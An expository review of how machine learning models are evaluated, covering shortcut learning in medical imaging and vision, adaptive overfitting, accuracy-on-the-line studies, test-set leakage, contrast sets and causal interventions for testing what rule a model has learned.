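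The positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, so it can fall even when the model works exactly as before. Zech and colleagues set their jointly trained network to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, where a third of the X-rays showed pneumonia, 49.1% of the images it flagged were positive. At the NIH, where about one in a hundred did, the share was 1.5%.

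A sepsis model may still rely on a shortcut. The second version of Epic's model uses drugs and procedures as inputs, so if doctors order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, its predictions could partly reflect that suspicion. Evaluators could check this by scoring only the predictions made before the first antibiotic order. A sharp drop in AUC among comparable patients would be evidence that the model relies on those orders, which a lower score at another hospital would not provide.

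### Ink, image sharpness and chest drains

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that used ink marks to diagnose skin lesions, a cue that may also reflect doctors' suspicions. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a network for telling melanomas from harmless moles that rated several moles as more suspicious when ink marks were beside them. With the marks present, its specificity, the share of harmless moles it classified correctly, fell significantly. Photographing the same mole before and after marking the skin gives particularly clear evidence of such a cue, because the patient and the correct diagnosis stay the same.

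Researchers often collected images of infected and uninfected patients separately for COVID-19 datasets, which gave these datasets the same flaw as the medical speech recordings from different rooms. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns about this problem and cites a network for CT scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. Separate collection could explain the drop, but there could be other causes.

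DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined which image features influenced the answers of recent systems for chest X-rays. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. This drop is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop alone, because DeGrave and colleagues also examined what the networks used.

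*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) applies the idea of a partial-input baseline to X-rays. Its "detectives" are networks that detect particular image properties unrelated to disease. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that cue. The detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They detected none in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but this rules out only the cues that they were able to detect.

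An external test can also miss a shortcut if the new hospital has the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on external data are not enough to show that a system relies on medically relevant signs. Zech and colleagues describe a likely example, a network that learns to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, so the network could learn to detect the drain instead. It could then score well at any hospital that uses drains but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. To check for this, developers would have to score the network separately on X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains.

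## Comparisons across many models and fresh test sets

Much of the evidence so far concerns models that have similar held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere. Developers, however, often have to choose between models whose scores are several points apart, and held-out scores have worked well for that. When researchers test hundreds of models on new data, the models with the highest held-out scores usually do best there too. This is the strongest objection to the view that held-out scores are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

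### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used image datasets. They returned to the original image sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling images, collecting 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested models from a decade of research on these sets.

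Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third place, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet, from 2012, stayed in 64th. Two straight lines summarise the results, with all accuracies in percent:

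CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was ten points better than another on the old ImageNet images was therefore about eleven points better on the new ones.

Sampling error cannot explain the drops, because 10,000 images give a margin of only about one point. The two main remaining possibilities are that years of tuning fitted the models to the old test images, or that the new images come from a slightly different distribution.

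### Adaptive overfitting

The first explanation is adaptive overfitting, which can arise when people use the same test to pick the best of many programs. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each program has a true accuracy of 50%, but the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the best score will typically be about 55%. Reporting only that score would overstate the program's true accuracy by about 5 points.

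If the developers fix all the models before testing any of them, they can widen the margin of error to cover every model at once. With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's 95% margin grows only from 1.4 percentage points for one model to 2.3 for 1,000 models.

Developers inflate test scores more when they use earlier scores to build the next model. Suppose they keep the 500 random programs with the highest scores and have them vote on each question. These programs averaged about 51.3% on the test, but the vote scores about 71% because it combines their small advantages. On new questions, the vote is still right only half the time.

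Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who reuses a holdout set. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout set. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both halves. A classifier that combined 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose them.

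Their remedy is a reusable holdout, which the analyst can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, the algorithm calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, so all the analyst learns about the holdout is that it roughly agrees. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some added noise. It stops answering after a set number of these disagreements.

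Each reply reveals so little about the holdout set that the analyst can ask very many questions without overfitting to it. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to four points.

The results on the rebuilt test sets don't look like adaptive overfitting. If later models had scored higher by fitting the old test images, their gains should have shrunk on the new images, but the gains grew. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that makes every model's score drop by about the same number of points.

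Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition and can tune their models to them. Kaggle releases the private scores at the end and uses them to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of adaptive overfitting.

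In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. The scores agreed closely even in the most popular competition, which had 35,247 submissions. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had a split that was not properly random, one took its examples from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of at most 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues also found gaps of about one point among the top submissions in some competitions. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

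This is good evidence that held-out scores usually measure what they are supposed to measure, even after people have used the test set heavily. It doesn't show which cues the models rely on, because both parts of a Kaggle test set come from the same pool.

### Why the new images were harder

If adaptive overfitting didn't cause the drops, the new images probably differed from the old ones. Recht and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They asked at least ten crowd workers whether each candidate ImageNet image showed the object in its label, and recorded the image's selection frequency, the share who said yes. They then chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

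This choice changed average accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy on the matched set was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original images, while accuracy on another set, made from the candidates with the highest selection frequencies, was 2.1 points higher. The difference between the two sets was as large as the range of accuracy among all the tested convolutional networks that were better than AlexNet, even though every image in both sets had passed a manual check for labelling errors.

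Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching, which they explain with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Suppose we look for coins that always land heads by flipping each coin in a large pile of fair coins ten times. About one in 1,024 will land heads every time. These coins match our criterion perfectly, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

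A high selection frequency from ten workers is partly luck. Luck probably played a larger part for a new candidate than for an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency, because the new candidates included many more unclear images. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images meant to match them. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from images that were also harder for people, and that part is not evidence that the models had learned the wrong concept.

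Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several networks to find the hard images in CIFAR-10 and three related test sets. They gave each image a confusion score, which measured how uncertain the networks' combined prediction was. The score averaged 0.36 on the original test images and 0.55 on the set Recht and colleagues built. Images with high scores accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. These images often lacked clear features, as when a plane had no visible wings or tail, and had backgrounds that were common in several categories.

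The networks also agreed with one another on some images that they got wrong. Şimşek and colleagues give the example of planes over the sea, a background that the networks associate with ships. Few of the plane images are conflict cases like these, so the drop in average accuracy shows little about how the networks handle them.

### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern on the rebuilt test sets might have held only for data collected in almost the same way as the original. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether it also held when the data changed more. They compared accuracy on a held-out set with accuracy on new data for more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks.

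To get straighter lines, they converted accuracies to probits. A probit expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The table gives the R² of each line. An R² of 1 means all the models lie exactly on the line.

| Training data | New test data | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
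| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

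For CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved the models along the line but not away from it. Even models trained on 1% of the images stayed on it. In such cases, the model with the best held-out score will probably also do best on the new data.

The bounds from domain adaptation theory limit how far the two accuracies can differ, but they don't predict the linear relationship in these results. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that does, although they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution on both test sets, the probits of the two accuracies lie on a straight line.

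For example, suppose difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 on both sets but averages 0.5 higher on the new one. A model with 90% accuracy on the old set will then have about 82% on the new one, and a model with 80% will have about 69%, so both accuracies fall but the ranking stays the same.

The high R² values also depend on the wide range of accuracy among the models. In the study by Recht and colleagues, accuracy on the original ImageNet images ranged from 21% to 83%. A line fitted over such a range is much less useful for choosing between two models half a point apart. The 100 copies of BERT, for instance, had nearly equal held-out scores but differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped.

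### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with a held-out accuracy of about 95%, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so random seeds do not fully explain it. The hospitals stained and photographed tissue samples differently, which would hurt a model that relied on stain colour. Training on images with strong artificial variations reduced the differences between models but did not eliminate them.

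Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, so the kind of change affects the strength of the relation, not just the size of the change.

Pretraining sometimes changes the relation too. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line. Networks never trained on CIFAR-10, but able to label its images using ImageNet categories, lost less accuracy between the original and rebuilt test sets. This suggests that training on CIFAR-10 makes models rely partly on patterns specific to its pool of images. But the networks never trained on CIFAR-10 still did worse on the rebuilt sets, which fits the other evidence that the new images were harder.

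A higher held-out score can even go with a lower score on new data. On Colored MNIST, a network that always follows the colour would score 85% on a held-out set and 10% on data where the link between colour and label is reversed. A network that always reads the digit correctly and uses only that to predict the label would score 75% on both. Between these extremes, each point lost on the held-out set goes with a gain of 6.5 points on the reversed data, so choosing by held-out score would select the worst network for that data.

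In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues found that held-out accuracy and accuracy on data from a different distribution can be inversely related in real datasets as well as artificial examples. They found this in several datasets and argued that earlier studies could have missed it because of the models they compared. Researchers who choose models by held-out accuracy may discard those that score lower on that measure but higher on data from a different distribution.

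*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), by Sanyal and colleagues, reports that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to produce a negative relation. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. This may lower accuracy only slightly on the held-out set but a lot when those features change. Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets did not fix the problem and could make it worse.

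Hu and colleagues trained six networks to classify faces as male or female, with hair colour as a possible cue, and tested them under two kinds of change in the test data. The published scores give a rank correlation between held-out and new accuracy of about 0.66 when the new faces had hair colours missing from the training set, and about −0.03 when the link between hair colour and gender changed instead.

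In the second case, the network with the lowest held-out score, 98.70%, came second on the new data, and the one with the highest, 99.80%, came fifth. All six scored below 38% there, much worse than guessing, so they must all have relied heavily on hair colour. But with so few networks, and held-out scores within about a percentage point of each other, the difference between the two rank correlations could be due to chance.

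### What a line says about the rule

Miller and colleagues propose a theory that gives the exceptions a common explanation. They consider simple classifiers that separate two clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. The new distribution changes the distance between the clouds and their spread, and also shifts them in a random direction. If that direction is independent of the classifiers, the shift hurts them all about equally when d is large, and their accuracies lie close to a line, with a possible deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But if someone chooses the direction after seeing what the classifiers rely on, the accuracies can stop following a line.

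A test made of conflict cases is a change of this second kind, because researchers choose the cases so that a suspected cue no longer predicts the right answer. Accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on HANS or on waterbirds photographed on land. The skill-and-difficulty model has the same limitation because it gives each model a single skill score, so it cannot distinguish between two equally skilled models that use different rules.

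A perfect line would not prove that the models had learned the intended concept either. Suppose many cow-and-camel classifiers differ in how well they recognise animals, but all rely on the background to the same extent. Each is right on a share a of photographs with a matching background and on half that share of conflict cases. If the background matches in 95% of the pool, the held-out accuracy is

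0.95a + 0.05 × a/2 = 0.975a.

In a new place where the background matches half the time, accuracy is

0.5a + 0.5 × a/2 = 0.75a.

Accuracy in the new place is always about 77% of held-out accuracy, so plotting one against the other in plain percentages gives a perfect straight line. The best classifier on the held-out set is also the best in the new place. Yet every classifier gets twice as many matching photographs right as conflict cases.

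The line helps a developer choose one of these classifiers, and the held-out scores lead to the right choice. But the line doesn't show whether any of them can recognise a cow on sand.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark able to measure reliance on shortcuts should not show a strong positive relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data. Most of the popular benchmarks for this purpose do show one, so they probably don't change the shortcuts in a way that hurts the models that use them. If so, the many examples of accuracy on the line are weak evidence that models avoid shortcuts.

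The cow-and-camel example suggests some caution about this argument, because a line can also appear when the new data do penalise the cue but all the models rely on it equally. To tell the two apart, researchers can add models trained to ignore the cue. If the new data penalise the cue, these models should lie above the line. Miller and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for any training method that claims to make models more robust, since a model on the line has improved no more than its held-out score would predict.

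### Leaked test data

All these comparisons assume that the models did not train on the test examples. If they did, the test set was never held out, and a high score may reflect memorised answers. Memorisation differs from reliance on a cue, because fresh questions of the same kind would expose memorisation but could still contain the cue. It also differs from adaptive overfitting, in which developers see only scores on the test set and never train on its answers.

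*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) argues that leaks of test questions into training data have become hard to prevent because developers train large models on so much of the internet. Developers may exclude a benchmark from the training data but still include the websites its questions came from. Secret test sets can also leak over time.

Leaked test questions can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Suppose model A answers 65% of new questions correctly and has seen none of the test questions. Model B answers only 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Model B's expected score is 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, so it appears better than model A. If both models had memorised the same share of the test, their scores would be too high but their order would stay the same.

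Talwar cites a comparison of language models' scores on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1K, a newer set of the same kind. The scores are correlated, but those on GSM8K may not accurately show how well a model solves new problems. Talwar therefore distinguishes benchmarking, which compares models, from evaluation, which estimates how well a particular model will do in use. A leaked test set may still be good enough for benchmarking.

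New problems of the same kind don't test whether a ranking carries over to a different task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) found that benchmarks often rank language models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed much better when every model was first fine-tuned on each benchmark's training data. Some of the disagreement therefore probably reflects how well each model's earlier training had prepared it for a particular benchmark. A developer who uses a model without such fine-tuning can't assume that the leader on one benchmark will also lead on another.

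Talwar also asks when a score can be trusted even though the model may have trained on every test example. If the evaluator sees only the model's answers to those examples, the score can be trusted only when a fairly small number of different inputs make up nearly all of what the model will encounter. Otherwise, a model could memorise the test, give the same answers as a good model, and fail on almost everything else.

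Some real tasks nearly meet this condition. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, the 10,000 most common words account for nearly 93% of the text, so a moderate number of words might be enough to test a system that reads English aloud. Talwar's other example is a transit agency's chatbot, which must answer "How much is a monthly pass?" Passengers will ask this constantly, so it belongs in the test even if the model has already seen the answer.

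For other tasks, evaluators can ask the model further questions and check whether its answers are consistent. A simple way is to reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, which does not change the correct answer. Talwar cites research in which this significantly lowered models' scores on several language and vision benchmarks. A model that had memorised the letter of the correct option would lose points, but so would one that had never seen the test and tended to choose the first option.

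## Tests that can separate a concept from a cue

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can expose a model that memorised the correct letter or one that always picks the first option. But if the correct option originally came first, both models still pick the first option after the reordering, so developers need a new question to tell them apart.

To support the claim that a model learned the intended concept, developers need evidence from inputs on which the concept and rival rules give different answers. They start by listing the rival rules, which they can find by auditing the data or studying how earlier models failed. For each rival, they find or make such inputs and work out in advance what scores the concept and the rival would get. They also need to check that the inputs are not too hard, for example by scoring people on the same inputs.

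### Comparing a model with its rivals

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset that allows this comparison. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time (an alley behind a sedan, for example, or a cow beside a truck). The matches are independent, so both cues are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the training pictures.

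The table gives the scores four rules would get, calculated from how the pictures are built. The last row gives the measured scores of a ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

| Rule | Data like the pool | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the car | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go by the background | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Go by the object | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
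| Majority vote of all three | 99.75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Trained network | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |

The network followed none of these rules exactly, but its scores look most like those of the majority vote. It usually answered correctly when one cue was misleading and incorrectly when both were. A test that changed only the background would have given a score of 82.3% and hidden most of the problem.

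Subgroup scores are the simplest way to use conflict cases that developers already have. They require a label for each cue and enough examples in each group, so Li and colleagues used a test set with groups of equal size.

If the pool has too few conflict cases, developers can collect data under other conditions. For example, they could train a model to predict what Python programs do and test it on Java programs. This test is fair only if the intended concept covers both languages. For developers who care only about Python, Python code in an unfamiliar style would be a better test.

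Shifted data can expose cues that nobody thought of, because many things change at once. For the same reason, a failure does not show which cue the model used, or even whether a cue caused the failure, as the comparisons between hospitals showed. A good score is evidence against reliance on a cue only if the new data break the link between that cue and the label.

### Changing one thing at a time

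*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) proposes a more controlled test. Experts make small edits to an example from the ordinary test set, usually changing the correct answer. The edited versions form a contrast set. They keep most of the original's cues, so a rule that relies on those cues gives the old answer, which is now usually wrong.

One of their pairs tests whether a program can work out the grammar of a sentence:

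- Original: "They demanded talks with local US commanders."
- Altered: "They demanded talks with great urgency."

In the original sentence, the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", because it describes whom the talks would be with. In the altered sentence, it belongs to "demanded", because it describes how they made the demand. A rival rule based only on the words "demanded talks with" would attach the phrase to the same word both times, so it would get exactly one of the two sentences right.

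Gardner and colleagues tested a parser on 150 such pairs of original and altered sentences. It chose the correct link in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the altered sentences, but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30%. It therefore got exactly one sentence right in 76% of pairs. A rule that ignores the end of the sentence would do so in every pair. The same type of parser had scored 95.7% on a standard test that covers all the links in a sentence.

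A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets the original and every altered version right. Gardner and colleagues measured it on ten datasets. On four of them, they also tested themselves on examples they had not personally altered. The table gives the scores in percent, though the exact measure depends on the task.

| Dataset and task | Model: original | Model: altered | Model: consistency | People: original | People: altered |
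|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a word refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES: apply a paragraph to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On IMDb, the model lost 9.6 points and people lost only 0.4, so the altered reviews were probably not much harder than the originals. On Quoref, the model lost 15.1 points and people lost 6.8, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

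For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 altered examples took roughly 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts make the edits without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the set may end up concentrated on that model's weaknesses.

Developers can also change the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, for example by photographing a mole before and after marking the skin. But a model that gives the same answer to every input passes any such test, so developers also need pairs in which the correct answer changes.

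### How many conflict cases are enough?

Suppose a model correctly labels 300 photographs of cows on sand. If it fails on a share p of such photographs and the photographs are independent, the probability of no failures in n photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With n = 300, p is about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a test of this size would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 photographs without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

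The 1% limit also requires the photographs to be independent. If the 300 photographs are frames from ten videos, and the model gets either every frame of a video right or every frame wrong, the developers have only ten independent cases, and the limit rises to about 26%.

The limit also applies only to photographs like those in the test. It doesn't cover cows on snow, or cows on sand in photographs that lack some other helpful cue present in all 300 test photographs. In UrbanCars, for instance, a network could pass a test that pairs cars with the wrong backgrounds by relying on the other objects in the images, as long as those objects still matched the cars.

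### Every test has a distribution of its own

The examples in a conflict test also come from a distribution, so a model could do well on them by using a different shortcut. The rule "anything on sand is a cow" would score 100% on the 300 photographs of cows on sand.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a similar problem in research on models that answer questions about pictures. These models often guess from the wording of the question. The VQA-CP benchmark was meant to penalise such guesses by dividing an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. As a result, the most common answers in training tended to be the rarest in the test, and many methods relied on this pattern.

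To demonstrate the flaw, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that uses only the first few words of the question and not the picture. It picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of one type of question in training and 10% in the test. The program answers "no" 90% of the time, so it gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test questions right.

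On the real benchmark, the program scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.8%. On questions about numbers, the program scored 49.3% and the best published method scored 31.1%. The program got almost nothing right on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work.

Two other common practices made the problem worse. Researchers used the test set to choose between models, which risks adaptive overfitting. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining their methods on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and reversing them lowers scores only slightly. On VQA v2's yes-or-no questions, the random program scored 64.1%, compared with 65.6% for a version that favoured common answers.

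On questions held out from VQA-CP's own training pool, the program scored 55.4%, compared with 70.1% for the other version. The ordinary holdout therefore exposed a shortcut that had raised the program's score on the shifted test. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, since a model that has learned the concept should do well whether or not the cue matches.

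In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods that do well on VQA-CP also avoid other cues. They built nine test sets, each for a different cue or combination of cues, such as the type of question, a keyword, or an object in the picture. For each set, they grouped held-out questions by the cue and kept those whose answers were rare in their group, such as a question about a banana with an answer other than "yellow".

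A standard model, UpDn, scored 41.6% on VQA-CP and averaged 46.8% on the nine sets. Adding LMH, a method for reducing reliance on the question type, raised the VQA-CP score to 52.0% but lowered the average to 45.9%. Another method, SSL, reached 57.6% on VQA-CP and averaged 45.6%. LXMERT, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text, scored 47.2% on VQA-CP but had the best average, 53.7%.

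LXMERT also had the highest score on the randomly held-out questions (72.2%), so here those questions were a better guide than VQA-CP to the average on the nine sets. Questions with rare answers may also be harder or more often mislabelled, so low scores on them may not be due only to reliance on cues.

A method can also reduce one cue's influence by increasing another's. Li and colleagues applied the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues to UrbanCars and varied which cue labels the method could use. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks.

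| Training | Data like the pool | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Worst-group, with background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Worst-group, with object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Worst-group, with both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels alone, the network did better when only the background was wrong but much worse when only the object was wrong. This is probably because the object still matched the car in about 95% of the pictures with the wrong background, so relying on the object was an easy way to improve accuracy on them. Developers who tested only for reliance on the background would have considered this network a success.

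These results justify distrusting any single shifted test, but such tests can still rule out hypotheses. The subgroup scores on UrbanCars ruled out that the ordinary network relied only on the car, only on the background, or only on the object.

Each test of this kind rules out some specific rival explanations of what the model learned. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule but cannot confirm that it has the right one, and that ordinary test sets have the same limitation. But developers can test for the rivals they have reason to suspect. If the model passes, any remaining shortcut must work on all those tests, so the result is evidence that the model learned the concept, though not proof. The evidence is stronger if developers keep some tests unused until the model is final.

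### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal workings can suggest cues, not yet considered by developers, that the model may be using instead of the intended concept. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output. Li and colleagues applied one to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in pictures of cartons it highlighted a watermark of Chinese characters. Many of the carton pictures in the training set had such a watermark.

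To test this hypothesis, they added a similar watermark to every image in the validation set. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Attribution had suggested that the watermark was a cue, and the altered images confirmed that the network relied on it. The original validation set had also contained a clue, since none of its carton pictures had the watermark and the network got only 48% of them right.

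Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information that probes find in it. Researchers run a language model on a positive film review and a negative one, then copy part of its internal state from the negative run into the positive run. If the model's output becomes more negative, this is evidence that the copied part influences the output.

Researchers often train an algorithm to find the part of a model's state that carries a concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this can be misleading. They found that copying a learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does, which is surprising because the whole state includes the part.

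A small example from their paper shows how this can happen. The state consists of two numbers, Δ is the difference in the state between the two runs, and w is the sensitivity of the output to each number. Copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ).

Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the runs differ only in the first number and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole state then has no effect on the output. But copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w, d = (1, 1)/√2, adds ½ to both numbers, although the second number is the same in both runs. The output therefore changes by ½. An algorithm trained to find large effects would choose this direction, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model uses it to represent the concept.

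Researchers usually check a learned direction on held-out examples. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide its effect on example i into two parts:

effectᵢ = s + rᵢ,

where s is the average effect over the distribution and rᵢ is specific to the example. On new examples from the same distribution, rᵢ averages zero, so held-out evaluation removes errors specific to the training examples. It does not remove errors that all the examples share, because these are part of s. In the two-number example, every new pair with the same Δ and w would again give ½.

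They also found this in real models. In one set of experiments on the last internal state before the output, there were 224 cases where some direction could have a larger effect than the whole state. On held-out prompts, the learned direction did so in 223 of them. On test sentences with different constructions, a larger effect was possible in only 97 of 210 cases, and the learned direction had one in 90 of those. Out-of-distribution tests therefore detected much of the problem, but not all of it.

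Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state, which requires no training. Most of the learned directions' excess effect over the copy disappeared when they trained the algorithm to match the copy's effect instead of maximising the effect. A larger effect is not by itself stronger evidence that the concept is present, though a large excess does not prove that it is absent.

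Interventions could also help test claims about goals. Suppose engineers record the part of the warehouse robot's internal state that seems to represent the red box's position while the box is on one shelf, then copy it into a run where the box is on the other. If the robot goes to the first shelf, that would be evidence that it uses the red box's position to choose where to go. The engineers would still have to test other possible goals, such as "fetch the brightest box", in rooms where the brightest box is not red.

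### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists four claims that developers might make about a model. C stands for a particular cue, S for a stated change in the data, and G for a goal.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs well on data like this pool. | A high score on independent held-out examples that the developers did not use to choose the model, with a margin of error | Which rule the model uses |
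| The model does not rely on cue C. | Equally good results when C matches the label and when it conflicts, with enough independent conflict cases, other cues varied too, and a check on difficulty | Reliance on cues that the test did not vary |
| The model applies the concept under shift S. | A high score on new data collected under S, with reliable labels, conflict cases for the likely rivals, and no use of these data to choose the model | Other shifts, and rivals that still fit the concept under S |
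| The agent pursues goal G. | Competent behaviour in many new situations where G and its named rivals call for different actions, with choices that fit predictions made in advance from G | Rivals that nobody named, and behaviour in situations unlike those tested |
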